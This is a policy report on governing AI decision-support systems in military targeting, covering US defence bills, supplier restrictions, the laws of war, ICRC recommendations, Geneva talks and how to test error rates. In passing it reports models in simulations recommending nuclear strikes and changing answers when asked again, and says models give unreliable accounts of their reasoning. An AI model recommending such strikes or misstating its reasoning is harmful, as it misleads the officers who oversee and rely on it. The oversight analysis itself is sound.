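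The committee adds that operators must be able to supervise the systems themselves, intervene, end their use of force and take manual control if something fails. Operators must also receive enough information to monitor what is happening. These conditions suit a weapon already in motion but are much less useful when a model only advises planners. If a model wrongly ranks a building third on a target list and planners copy that ranking into that night's air tasking order, switching off the model doesn't remove the building from the order. Someone has to notice the mistake and cancel the mission.

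The requirement to keep records of target selection data and logic is more useful when AI gives advice. After Minab, such records might have shown within days whether staff saw the alerts about old intelligence. "Logic" is harder to record when a language model has written the recommendation, because the reasons the model gives are unreliable. A more dependable record would contain the request, the documents the model received, the exact version of the model and its reply, so that investigators could run the same request again.

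The draft would also create a repository of incidents, including failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. It would write the directive's senior review into law and have the Pentagon's operational test office check that systems work against enemies who adapt. NOTUS also reports that the military would have to share details of its AI safety testing with Congress, and could not use AI to track people or groups in the United States for activities the Constitution protects. Another section, from a bill by the Democrat Mark Kelly and the Republican Tom Cotton, would make the Pentagon assess whether AI is eroding essential military skills. Targeting analysts who only ever correct AI drafts raise a similar concern.

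The nuclear provision is the firmest. It would prohibit using AI or autonomous systems for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Members of both parties proposed a similar ban in 2023. On a narrow reading, the provision would still let a planner ask a model for courses of action in a crisis and pass a list that includes a nuclear strike to a person who decides. In the simulations described earlier, models sometimes recommended a nuclear strike, and often gave a different answer when asked again.

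### The House text and the separate bills

The House Armed Services Committee approved a shorter text on 5 June. It would require the Pentagon to update its own directive on autonomous systems and military AI, and to consider many of the same issues. Liang describes it as less specific than the Senate version and more deferential to the Pentagon. Since Trump ordered an update on the same day, the House instruction might add little beyond a list of subjects to consider. The case for this approach is that technology changes faster than statutes. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican from South Dakota, told NOTUS that a policy on AI can be out of date within six months. The case against it is that officials can weaken a policy as quickly as they can improve it, sometimes without telling anyone, which is how they revised the targeting doctrine.

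Several senators introduced separate bills in early June. Senator Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) has the widest reach, covering any autonomous weapon system "or artificial intelligence capability" that the Pentagon develops, buys or operates. That would include Maven, and perhaps GenAI.mil if someone used it to help prepare an attack. The bill defines "ultimate human responsibility" as the ability to exercise informed human agency. A commander must be able to understand the setting the system works in, supervise or stop its use of force, and make sure it complies with the law.

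This definition improves on "appropriate levels" because it gives an investigator something specific to check. However, officers may not use the abilities it describes. An officer with good training, a working stop button and full access to the sources may still approve a target after 20 seconds because 50 more are waiting. Kelly's bill also softens many of its design rules with the words "to the maximum extent practicable" or "when appropriate given system design".

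Some of its less prominent provisions may matter more. Operators would have to take regular tests in identifying targets by hand, and could report concerns about a system without fear of reprisal. Training would continue as the software changed, which would help analysts who had learned to spot one model's mistakes switch to another model. The Pentagon would also model its incident repository on aviation safety reporting, in which people describe near misses so that others can avoid accidents.

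Under the bill, staff would report cases in which AI selected a target that went against the commander's intent or the rules of engagement, even if nobody attacked it. If a model put the clinic on a target list and a reviewer removed it, a report would let the Pentagon warn other headquarters and look for the same fault elsewhere. The repository would still miss errors that nobody noticed. An official could also argue that a bad recommendation is not a reportable selection, since the Pentagon maintains that its software does not "select" targets. The bill's separate category for failures of interaction between people and machines might cover such cases.

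Kelly's strictest rule would apply only to systems that could select and engage targets without human supervision, not to those that only give advice. Before troops could use such a system, a team of independent testers would have to try to fool it, and the head of the test office would then have to certify it.

Senator Adam Schiff's bill, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, explicitly mentions recommendations. It covers weapon systems that use AI to "create, generate, prioritize, recommend, or engage targets or courses of action". With some exceptions, all of these systems would need senior review, including the semi-autonomous ones that the directive exempts. Operators would also promptly receive information about the quality and sufficiency of the data behind a system's output. A warning that the Minab file relied on seven-year-old imagery would closely fit this requirement,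 because it concerns data quality.

But Schiff's text still applies to an "autonomous weapon system or semi-autonomous weapon system", so if the Pentagon treats Maven as software and not as a weapon, the word "recommend" will not bring it under the bill. Schiff's definition of an autonomous weapon is also broader than the directive's, because it includes a weapon that can "identify, select, or engage" targets alone. The "or" means that a drone that can only recognise a tank and then waits for permission might count as autonomous. The bill elsewhere lists identifying potential targets as a function of a semi-autonomous weapon, so lawyers would have to decide which definition applied.

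Schiff would also make one commander accountable for each engagement or class of engagements, however much the AI contributed, so that officers could not blame the software. Under the bill, this would be the highest-ranking officer in the chain of command with authority over the system. For a platform with more than 100,000 users, that could be a general who never saw the target. A general can slow the pace of strikes or hire more reviewers, which a captain at a screen cannot. But the bill also calls for this officer to exercise "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control", and nobody can do that personally for hundreds of targets a day.

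Kirsten Gillibrand's bill of 2 June would restrict AI in nuclear weapons more than the committee's text does, because it would ban the use of AI in nuclear targeting as well as in launch decisions. A model could not, for example, help list the places a nuclear missile would hit. The bill's definition of an autonomous weapon system, in the text published by the U.S. Congress, closely follows the directive's. Elissa Slotkin introduced a separate proposal, and Liang notes that the Democratic senators' proposals give more specific protection against domestic surveillance than the committee's text does.

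| Text | What it covers | What it would mean for targeting advice |
|---|---|---|
| Senate committee draft | Autonomous weapons and military AI | Human judgment whenever AI helps to plan an attack, plus records of target selection |
| House committee draft | An instruction to update the directive | Whatever the Pentagon decides to write |
| Kelly | Autonomous weapons and any AI capability | Training, records and incident reports, but no certification |
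| Schiff | Weapon systems that use AI to recommend, rank or engage targets | Strong duties if the software counts as part of a weapon system, otherwise none |
| Gillibrand | Nuclear targeting, among other subjects | A ban on AI in choosing nuclear targets |
| Bipartisan House bill of July | Targets generated by AI | A check against a non-AI source for five years |

The last bill in the table, described in the discussion of human review, is the narrowest and the easiest to apply. An auditor could check whether a file contains a second source without having to decide whether Maven is a weapon or whether anyone's judgment was appropriate.

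### The defence bill in December 2026

None of these provisions was law in early December. The House passed its version of the defence bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). The Senate committee had approved its own by 18 to 9, but a vote on 14 July to begin debate in the full Senate received only 50 of the 60 votes it needed, with 46 against. By mid-November the Senate had not returned to the bill, and staff from the two committees were negotiating a compromise.

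Negotiators were still working on the final bill at the start of December. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a push by members of both parties to include limits on AI chip exports in it. Senator Tim Kaine expected Congress to settle the policy bill and the defence spending bill at the same time (Defense Daily, *Kaine*). The Pentagon's temporary funding was due to run out on 11 December, which gave Congress a reason to hurry, although it could extend the funding again.

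If Congress does not finish by 3 January 2027, both versions expire and the work starts again under Democratic leadership. Reed, whose bill supplied much of the Senate text on AI, is in line to chair the Senate committee, so the provisions could return in a similar or stronger form. Adam Smith, who is in line to lead the House committee, has promised more public testimony from senior defence officials. Hearings could reveal whether the Pentagon has finished rewriting the directive and, unlike most new laws, do not need the president's signature.

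### What suppliers forbid

Contracts can limit the use of a model even where no law or policy does. Anthropic refused to allow two uses, fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance inside the United States. The Pentagon wanted the contract to permit all lawful purposes, and when Anthropic refused, it took what Liang calls unprecedented action against the company.

Neither exclusion, on its face, would stop an officer from asking Claude to rank buildings for a strike. By some accounts, the military used Claude for similar work in Iran while Anthropic was publicly defending both exclusions. The dispute was about whether AI may attack targets without a person's approval, not whether it may help choose them.

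OpenAI's limits probably do not rule out targeting advice either, although one could argue that a "high-stakes" decision is still effectively automated if a person approves it in 20 seconds. The Pentagon's May agreements with Google and seven other companies are for "lawful operational use", which allows targeting advice unless a law forbids it. Directive 3000.09 probably does not cover such advice either, so the law of war is the main outside limit on it for now.

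The dispute with Anthropic also went to court. A court in California ruled in August 2026, and a divided D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, ruled on 25 September. Judges can decide whether the government treated a supplier lawfully, but such a ruling doesn't show how well a model ranks buildings as targets.

### Elected control and technical knowledge

The Pentagon has a good argument for "all lawful purposes". Voters choose the president and Congress, who decide what the armed forces may do, but nobody elected the board of an AI company. If an executive can forbid a use that the law allows, the executive is making defence policy. On this view, a supplier that adds its own rules takes some control away from the operators and commanders who must answer for a strike.

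The need for reliable supply strengthens the argument. A commander needs to know before an operation begins that the model will respond. Replacing Anthropic's products took the Pentagon months, so a supplier that cut off access in the middle of a war could put troops in danger. However, this is a better argument against sudden withdrawal than against restrictions agreed in advance, which the Pentagon can plan around. Having eight suppliers also makes each company's terms less important.

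The suppliers' best argument is that a lawful use can still be a bad idea if the model does it badly. The developer knows how it trained the model, which tests the model failed and which uses nobody has tested, while an officer sees only a fluent answer. An Anthropic official had said that the company had not validated Claude for compiling target lists. A customer should want such a warning. When a manufacturer warns that an aircraft's wings may fail above a certain speed, the Air Force does not usually treat the warning as an attempt to make defence policy.

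The suppliers' case is weaker where the comparison with aircraft doesn't hold. An aircraft's speed limit is a fact about the machine, whereas a ban on domestic surveillance is a judgment about what a government should do to its citizens. The ban could matter more if a model is very good at surveillance, but the company's engineers have no special authority on whether to impose it. The exclusion for autonomous weapons is a mixture of the two. Better test results could one day remove the reason for it if that reason is the model's error rate, but no result would be enough if the reason is a belief that a person should always make the decision to kill.

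Suppliers also know less than this argument assumes. The same Anthropic official said that the company could not tell how the military was using Claude. A developer that cannot see the classified files, the other software in Maven or the results of the strikes can describe how its model generally behaves, but cannot judge whether the whole system is safe. The Pentagon can see all of this but may not know how the model was trained, so each side needs information from the other to judge the risk properly.

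The Pentagon and its AI supplier could share the work of setting limits without giving the supplier a veto. The company would list the uses it had tested, the results and the failures it knew about. The Pentagon could go beyond that list if a named official signed for the decision and explained what further testing justified it. This would fit the Pentagon's principle of "explicit, well-defined uses" and could work under a contract for "any lawful use". The company would have to state in writing that nobody had tested its model on target lists, and an officer would have to decide whether to use it for them anyway.

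## What do the laws of war and international proposals require?

An officer who uses an untested model to build a target list still has to obey the laws of war. The duties of distinction, proportionality and precautions contain no mention of AI and no exception for it. In its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a neutral body that states have charged with protecting people in armed conflict, reads these duties to mean that the people who plan, decide on or carry out an attack must judge for themselves whether it is lawful. They may use software to help, but they cannot satisfy the law by showing that a program recommended the target.

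### Distinction when the label reads "probable"

According to ICRC's *Frequently asked questions*, a building is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite advantage in the circumstances at the time. Suppose a commander receives the file on the hypothetical two-storey building, which a model has labelled a "probable rocket store". If the enemy removed the rockets for good last week, the building no longer meets that test, even if the label was accurate a month ago.

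Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that most states have joined, requires attackers to treat a normally civilian building as civilian if they are in doubt. The treaty does not set a percentage for how much doubt rules out an attack. Even if an AI system's scores are well calibrated, about one in five buildings that it rates 0.8 likely to be military targets will not be, and the commander still has to decide whether that leaves too much doubt to attack.

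The clinic on the ground floor also has special protection as a medical facility. It loses that protection only if someone uses it to harm the enemy, and normally only after the other side has ignored a warning from the attacker. So a commander who confirmed that there were rockets upstairs could not move the building up the list on that basis alone.

### What "feasible" checking means

When Britain joined the Protocol, it said it understood "feasible" to mean "practicable or practically possible" in all the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military ones. Staff planning a strike 72 hours ahead can check far more than soldiers under fire from a window, and it would be hard to argue that a five-minute search for recent notices about an address was impracticable.

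A shortage of time is harder to judge when the attacker created it. If a headquarters accepts 2,000 target nominations but has enough reviewers for only 1,000, each reviewer can truthfully say there was no time to search. But the duty also binds the people who plan the attacks, and they could have chosen a slower pace. This argument is more convincing for a planned campaign, because without it an army could reduce its legal duties by buying faster software, and less so when a delay would let the enemy launch its missiles.

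AI can also make more checking feasible. The ICRC recommends using open online sources to locate civilians in cities, and it thinks AI can probably help collect that information. If a force has software that can compare 3,000 targets with public maps in an afternoon, it can no longer claim that the comparison would take too many analysts. The same duty may therefore require more checking from a force with good software than from one without it.

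### Why proportionality is hard to score

In some countries, according to the ICRC, a computer estimates how many civilians an attack will kill, and commanders use the result as one source of information. The estimate doesn't measure the attack's military advantage, which must be weighed against the civilian harm. Suppose the software estimates that destroying a building will kill six civilians. If the building holds rockets that the enemy will fire at a town tomorrow, the military advantage is large. If it holds empty crates, the estimate is still six deaths, but the advantage is tiny and those deaths would clearly be excessive.

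For a program to produce the final answer, engineers would have to express military advantage in the same units as human lives, and the law sets no rate for converting one into the other. If engineers chose a rate, they would be making the judgement in advance for thousands of buildings they knew nothing about. The advantage also depends on facts that may not be in the file, such as whether the enemy has ten other stores nearby.

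Numerical estimates are useful partly because two officers with the same facts may reach opposite decisions, and a written estimate at least shows what each assumed. They are most useful for comparing ways of attacking the same target. If a night attack would destroy the same rockets as a day attack but kill one person instead of six, a commander can see that it is better without deciding how many deaths destroying the rockets would justify. The duty of precautions also favors it. A ceiling on civilian deaths, like the 15 or 20 that Israeli officers described, is much more dangerous if commanders treat every attack below it as proportionate.

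### Who answers for a mistake

A group of government experts has spent years in Geneva drafting possible rules on autonomous weapons. Its December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), affirms that the laws of war place obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, and that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines". The practical reasons are that a court cannot punish a program and that a program cannot compensate a victim's family or discipline the staff who misused it.

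A state is responsible for unlawful attacks by its armed forces even if no individual has committed a crime. Individual guilt is harder to establish, because prosecutors usually have to prove what the accused knew or intended. A commander who reasonably trusted a file that mislabelled a building may be innocent, and so may the analyst who made the error years earlier and the engineer whose software copied it. ThePrint reported in March 2026 that some governments want new rules to close supposed gaps of this kind, while the United States and Russia, among others, consider existing law sufficient. The problem is older than AI, but software can divide one decision among more people.

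### Legal review under Article 36

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I applies before anyone plans a particular strike. It requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. A means is roughly the tool, and a method is the way of using it. A new missile needs a review, but governments and lawyers can disagree about whether a program that recommends targets for the missile needs one too.

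The ICRC argues that software which influences how forces use weapons is part of a method of warfare. Suppose a headquarters sends aircraft every night to bomb the top ten buildings on a model's list. Whether the attacks are lawful then depends more on the list than on the bombs, so lawyers who review only the bombs will miss the main danger. The ICRC says that states "must" review software that forms part of a weapon system or of the process for using one. For all other software involved in decisions to use force or detain people, it says only that they should consider a review, at least as good practice.

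The case for a narrower reading starts with the fact that armies do not treat maps, telephones and intelligence reports as weapons, even though all of them influence where bombs fall. Advisory software injures nobody unless a person acts on its advice, and that person can reject it. Lawyers reviewing a general-purpose chatbot could say only that its legality depends on how it is used. Their reviews might also never end, because the ICRC wants a new one whenever a change alters what the software does, and Hegseth wants troops to have new models within 30 days of release.

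The comparison with maps is fair for a program that only displays information, but weaker for one that names or ranks targets, which a map does not do. "It depends on the use" can also be a helpful answer if the lawyers spell out the conditions. They might approve a model for summarising reports but not for ranking buildings, or require imagery less than a month old.

State practice does not settle the dispute. The United States has not joined the Protocol, but it reviews weapons under its own policy, and Directive 3000.09 probably does not cover headquarters software. Turkey, another non-party, told the Geneva group in September 2026 that each state should conduct reviews in line with its own obligations, according to a United Nations transcript. Governments rarely publish their reviews, so one could be reviewing advisory software without outsiders knowing. The December draft only encourages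 them to exchange review practices, subject to national security and commercial secrecy.

### The Red Cross recommendations on decision support

The ICRC's submission ends with 16 preliminary recommendations on AI decision support systems. The table shows how seven of them apply to the building with the clinic.

| Recommendation | What it would mean for the building |
|---|---|
| Assess all reasonably available sources and never rely on the software's output alone | An officer looks for recent local records as well as reading the summary |
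| Show users how current the data is and let them challenge the output | The screen gives the date of the "warehouse" entry and a way to dispute it |
| Use data on civilians as well as on the enemy | The database includes clinics and the hours when people visit them |
| Restrict software to tasks and settings for which it has been tested and reviewed | A model tested only on summaries does not rank the building |
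| Train users to recognise the system's limits and their own automation bias | The analyst knows that a fluent summary may leave out a notice |
| Preserve "tactical patience" by slowing down at certain points | Staff pause between nomination and ranking to look for new information |
| Review how the software performed and suspend it if problems appear | After a mistaken strike, staff stop using the function until engineers have fixed and retested it |

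The ICRC's rule on sources is stricter than the July House bill, which would require one source that does not use AI. The ICRC would have the officer check all sources reasonably available. This protects better against an old database entry, but it is harder for an auditor to verify.

The ICRC would also rule out decision support systems in nuclear command and control, which goes further than the Senate committee's ban on AI in launch decisions. It would forbid armed forces from feeding AI recommendations directly into weapons that attack people without further human intervention. In prisons and camps, where software may advise on whom to detain and for how long, it wants staff to keep direct contact with detainees. It also wants developers to reduce bias in the data, for example by including information on sex, age and disability. This could matter for a system like Lavender if its data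 made ordinary young men look like fighters.

The ICRC accepts that well-designed software can protect civilians. It suggests building tools that track where civilians are or recognise the emblems on protected buildings.

One ICRC recommendation is that users should be able to understand the causal link between a system's inputs and outputs, and the weight given to each set of data. A scheduling algorithm can come close to meeting this standard, but a language model cannot, because the reasons it gives for its outputs are unreliable. The ICRC asks developers only to "maximize" transparency, so a state could argue that it had done its best. On a strict reading, however, the recommendation would rule out using today's language models to rank targets.

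Tactical patience also has a drawback, since a Ukrainian gun crew that waits may lose a moving vehicle. The ICRC replies, in effect, that speed can also cause miscalculation and escalation, and it asks for delay only at certain points. Delay is easier to accept when the target is a building, because it will not move.

### Declarations, resolutions and published policies

In December 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on military AI, which states that international law applies throughout the life cycle of these systems (UN General Assembly, *UNGA Resolution on AI in the military domain*, 2024). The United States and Britain sponsored the draft. A year later, the United States voted against the follow-up resolution, which passed by 167 votes to 5 and arranged informal talks in Geneva, according to a United Nations record. The Assembly also adopted a resolution on AI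 in nuclear command systems. Klare (2025) reported in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that Russia and the United States had opposed both texts in committee.

General Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind states, and neither do the political declaration on military AI that the United States launched in 2023 or the principles that NATO and the British defence ministry have published. The declaration and the principles cover military AI in general, including software that only gives advice.

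| Text | Human judgement | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| UN resolution on military AI, 2024 | A human-centred approach | No specific standard |
| UN resolution on nuclear command, 2025 | Human control and oversight of command systems, including those with AI | No specific standard |
| US-led political declaration, 2023 | Users trained to make informed judgements and resist automation bias | Rigorous testing within well-defined uses, throughout the system's life |
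| NATO principles, 2021 | Appropriate judgement and care, with clear human responsibility | Testing and assurance within well-defined uses |
| British policy, 2022 | "Context-appropriate" human involvement in weapons that select and attack targets | Systems must be demonstrably reliable, robust and secure |

An inspector could use the three texts with testing standards to ask, for example, whether anyone had defined target ranking as a use and tested the model for it. But none of them sets a minimum review time or a maximum number of errors, and no outside inspector enforces them. NATO can apply its principles to its own version of Maven, which it bought in 2025.

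Support for further voluntary standards is also limited. At a 2026 conference in Spain on responsible military AI, only 35 of 80 states signed a list of recommendations, which included assessing the risks in more detail, according to heise's *Struggle for Rules for AI Use in War*.

### "Meaningful human control"

Campaigners often ask for "meaningful human control" over the use of force. The campaign group Article 36, named after the rule on weapons reviews, popularised the phrase from 2013. The word "meaningful" is meant to exclude cases where a person presses a button without the information or time to decide otherwise.

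The December draft from the governments' talks in Geneva calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Human Rights Watch (2026) asked the group to attach the word "human" to both judgement and control, because otherwise a weapon's own software could arguably provide the control. At the final session, Turkey's delegate stated for the record that "control and human judgment" neither creates a new legal standard nor requires constant direct control. The wording may therefore prove as flexible as the Pentagon's "appropriate levels".

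The measures listed under the phrase are more precise. Under the December draft, states should limit what types of target a weapon can attack by itself, where and for how long it can operate, and how many attacks it can make. They should also be able to deactivate it in time. The drafters had drones and similar weapons in mind, but a headquarters could apply the limit on numbers by capping target nominations per shift.

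### The Geneva decision of November 2026

On 21 November 2026, the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particularly harmful weapons, agreed to spend two years developing an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. They left open whether it will be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reported that the mandate uses "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate".

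The decision falls well short of what most governments wanted. In October, 163 states had voted in the General Assembly for negotiations on rules, with five against and nine abstaining, according to Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*. But the convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. Seven countries proposed talks on a protocol that would ban some autonomous weapons and restrict others. About 100 states supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Al Bayan's *من يقرر إطلاق النار؟* (2026), which cites Reuters.

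The new instrument will probably not cover most targeting advice. The December draft describes an autonomous weapon as an integrated combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. A model that ranks 40 buildings for a commander to approve and pilots to bomb does not fit this description, because no weapon selects the targets. Campaigners use a similar definition. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) describes autonomous weapons as systems that select and engage targets using sensors rather than human input.

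Advice could still matter in borderline cases under the definition. Before the experts adopted their final report on 4 September, their chair, Robert in den Bosch, recorded how they understood the definition. It applies based on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended, and it covers a weapon that chooses its own targets from a general class. The chair distinguished a general class from a "specific group of targets", which he defined as a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack "have themselves determined", such as a formation they have identified.

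Suppose a model proposes the 40 buildings, an officer approves the whole list in a minute, and drones attack all 40 without further instructions. The officer's government could say that a person determined the group, while a critic could say that the model determined it and the officer only agreed. The chair's example slightly favours the critic, but he did not mention lists written by software. The question would arise only if the drones could attack by themselves, so it would not arise if pilots were given the same list.

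The ICRC (2026) also wants autonomous weapons restricted to objects that are military by nature. A tank qualifies, but a warehouse does not, because it becomes a target only through its use. Under that rule, a drone could not choose on its own to attack the invented building, though a commander advised by AI could still order the strike.

### A ban on AI in targeting, or voluntary standards

The broadest proposal would keep AI out of targeting altogether. Governments and campaigners discussed it in Geneva in June 2026, at talks the UN General Assembly had arranged. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, reports that the options ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to a voluntary pledge to exclude AI from decisions involved in killing people. The participants reached no consensus, and the United States did not attend.

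A ban is attractive because nobody would have to work out whether an officer who accepted a machine's suggested target in 20 seconds had exercised real judgement. Many participants also worried that AI speeds up decisions and leaves less time for informed judgement. But a complete ban would cover software that spots a tank in an open field, and perhaps software that finds a school on a target list. A treaty could instead let AI raise objections to a target but not propose one. Inspectors would struggle to enforce either version, since a ranking on a classified server leaves much less evidence than a drone does.

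Russia opposes any binding measure. In September it told the convention's other members that existing law fully applies to weapons with AI, that it saw no convincing case for further restrictions, and that each state should choose its own form of human control, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. It also argued that autonomous weapons could reduce harm. The United States proposed a five-year process leading to a non-binding text. Austria, which wants a treaty, complained that a few delegations had forced the deletion of important paragraphs at the last minute.

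As supporters of existing law point out, attackers already have a duty to verify their targets. That duty applied at Minab but did not prevent the strike on the school. A treaty on autonomous weapons would probably not have covered that strike, because people ordered it. For software that only advises, the voluntary texts currently cover more than the binding rules most governments want, but a state can ignore these texts without breaking any law.

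## What testing would justify use in targeting?

The US-led declaration on military AI calls for rigorous testing within well-defined uses, and NATO's members adopted a similar principle. Neither specifies how many cases a system must pass or whether an officer should be using it during the test. A headquarters that wants a language model to help rank buildings as targets has to decide both.

### The model, the user and the whole process

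Testers can start with the model alone, giving it cases they already know the answers to and counting its mistakes. The cases might be 300 files on buildings, some of which hold rockets. Testers can also run each file several times to see whether the answer changes, as it often did in the nuclear simulations. This is the cheapest kind of test because a computer can do much of the marking.

To test how well officers work with the model, testers can plant errors in the material the officers review. They might remove the clinic from a summary and see whether the officer notices. Some officers should work without the model so that testers can tell whether it helps. This kind of test can estimate c, the share of errors that reviewers catch, but the estimate will be rough unless the test is large. If officers catch 80 of 100 planted errors, the true share probably lies between 71% and 87%. They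 might therefore miss 13% to 29% of errors, and the expected harm at the top of that range is more than twice the harm at the bottom.

A test of the whole process starts with raw reports and old database entries and ends with a strike order that nobody carries out. The school in Minab shows why this is necessary. An officer who compared a ranking with the target database would have found no discrepancy, because the analyst's note about the school was in a separate tool. To find this kind of fault, testers would have to enter a correction in one database and check whether it reached the officer approving the strike.

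Good test results for the model alone do not guarantee good results when officers use it. Officers may stop looking for mistakes if a model rarely makes any, and a weaker model can be useful if its mistakes are obvious.

### Why good summaries do not predict good rankings

A tester can check a summary against the documents, but they can't confirm from those documents whether a building holds rockets tonight. A model can therefore summarise a file perfectly and still recommend the wrong building.

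Averages can also hide the errors that matter most. If a file contains 50 facts and the model keeps 49 of them, it scores 98%. That would be excellent for a maintenance report, but in a targeting file the missing fact may be the presence of a clinic. Tests for targeting should therefore count the files in which the model lost a fact that would have changed the decision, even if this gives a much worse score.

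How targets should be ranked depends partly on what the commander wants. Two good officers may disagree about whether a rocket store matters more than a radar station, so there may be no correct order to test against. Testers can assess lawfulness and ranking separately. In an invented or well-documented case, there is a right answer about whether a building is a lawful target, so testers can count the model's errors. For the order of the lawful targets, they can only measure how often the model agrees with officers who have the same instructions, and compare that with how often the officers agree with each other.

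Records of past strikes already exist and can be used for testing, but an attacker usually learns what was really at a site only if someone later visited it or photographed it well. Test ranges avoid this problem because the testers know what they put in each building, but the ranges have no families, bakeries or council notices unless the testers add them.

### Bad data, deception, poor sensors and haste

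Owen Daniels, a researcher at CSET, told Military Times (*Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, 2026) that human judgment over a military AI system requires a robust understanding of the conditions in which it works. Testers can find the limits of those conditions only by also testing the system outside them.

Realistic test data includes flaws such as two spellings of one village, an undated entry or an untranslated notice. If testers tidy the files first, they remove the problems that cause many of the errors. Testing for deception requires a team that plays the enemy and tries to fool the system. This team should see which decoys worked and then try again, as a real enemy would.

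Tests for degraded sensors should include blurred pictures and two-day gaps caused by cloud or jamming. The most useful result is whether the software reports that it lacks evidence or gives a confident answer anyway. Tests for time pressure should give officers a full queue for a whole shift, because an officer who catches every planted error with 14 minutes for each file may miss many with less than four.

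These conditions can also occur together. Four conditions, each present or absent, make 16 combinations, and testing each combination on 300 files would require 4,800 files. A headquarters short of time could start by testing with all four present. If the system passes, it will probably pass the easier combinations too, and if it fails, the testers can remove one condition at a time to find the cause.

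### How many clean cases are enough?

Suppose a system makes an error with probability p in each case, and the cases are independent. The chance that it gets through n cases without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small. If the true error rate were 1%, a system would get through 300 cases without a mistake only about one time in 20.

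| Cases with no errors | 95% upper bound on the error rate | Errors at that rate in 1,000 nominations |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% | 100 |
| 300 | About 1% | 10 |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% | 1 |
| 30,000 | About 0.01% | 0.1 |

The true error rate may be far below the bound. But a headquarters that handles 1,000 nominations a day and has only 300 test cases, all without an error, cannot rule out nearly ten errors a day before review. One error in the 300 cases would raise the bound to about 1.6%, and two would raise it to about 2.1%.

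Independent test cases are hard to get. If 3,000 test pictures show only 300 buildings, and the model misreads walled compounds, it will probably misread all ten pictures of each compound. The test then provides little more evidence than 300 independent cases would, and the bound on the error rate is closer to 1% than to 0.1%.

Unrepresentative cases can make a test even more misleading. Suppose a model errs on 0.5% of ordinary buildings and 10% of disguised ones. In a test where 5% of the buildings are disguised, its overall error rate is just under 1%. If the enemy disguises 30% of its buildings, the same model's error rate rises to about 3.4%. A test of 300 buildings with the original mix would include only 15 disguised ones. Even if the model made no errors on them, the result would not rule out an 18% error rate on disguised buildings.

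No formula determines which error rate is acceptable. One reasonable standard is that officers should make fewer serious errors with the software than without it, on the same kinds of file. This comparison needs a large test too. If the old process makes errors in 2% of files and the new one in 1%, testers need roughly 2,300 files per process for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They could use fewer if both processes handled the same files.

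### Changing the model inside Maven

Any such test result would have become less useful when the Pentagon replaced Claude inside Maven in 2026. If Claude had passed 3,000 cases without an error, that would not have put a bound on the error rate of ChatGPT or Grok. Emil Michael publicly compared the models on how much users liked them and how fast they ran, not on error rates. He also told reporters, including Vincent, that the leading model changes every month and maybe every week. That is a good reason for the Pentagon to keep several suppliers, but each switch makes some of its test results out of date.

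When the model changes, earlier tests of the database, the map and the scheduling algorithm still count if engineers have left those parts alone. Testers can also reuse their test files, because whether a building is a clinic does not depend on the model. They need to keep some of these files secret, or developers may train later models on them.

Retesting the officers takes longer. At 15 minutes a file, 3,000 reviews would take 750 hours, or a little over three 12-hour shifts for 20 people. Most of the expense is in building thousands of realistic files. If the Pentagon paid for that once, it could test a new model properly and still come close to Hegseth's aim of giving troops new models within 30 days of release.

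### GAO's survey of ten projects

GAO's October 2026 study gives some idea of how the Pentagon handles these questions. Auditors surveyed ten parts of the department, including the armed services, about one AI project each. The projects included automatic target recognition and AI agents.

Part of the survey covered the Pentagon's six "Responsible AI" tenets, which the deputy secretary set out in May 2021 to put the department's ethical principles into practice. DSIAC's *U.S. Department of Defense Responsible Artificial Intelligence Strategy and Implementation Pathway* lists them as governance, warfighter trust, the product and acquisition life cycle, requirements validation, a responsible AI ecosystem and the AI workforce. WSKG's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* reports that Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO review, told NPR that the tenets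 came in a memo, not a department instruction. The tenets were not rules, although staff understood that they were important.

Six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations, and four said theirs had not. The teams that identified risks may well be the more careful ones, since every targeting system has risks and a team has to look for them before it can test for them.

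Four officials said the requirements for their project did not align with the tenets. Testers check a system against its requirements. If the department asks for a ranked list in ten seconds but sets no limit on wrong targets, a system can pass its tests and still be dangerous.

Seven officials said their system's outputs would be continuously monitored after deployment, and three did not know whether they would be, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Some of the projects were at an early stage, which may explain some of the uncertainty. But a team that plans monitoring late may find that the software does not save the records that monitoring requires.

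The survey is better evidence that such gaps exist than of how common they are, because its answers cannot represent the whole department. Its ten projects are under 3% of the 378 that officials had counted, and officials thought the true total was probably higher. The survey ran from June to August 2025, before the war with Iran and Hegseth's January 2026 strategy, though the project summaries were current to March 2026.

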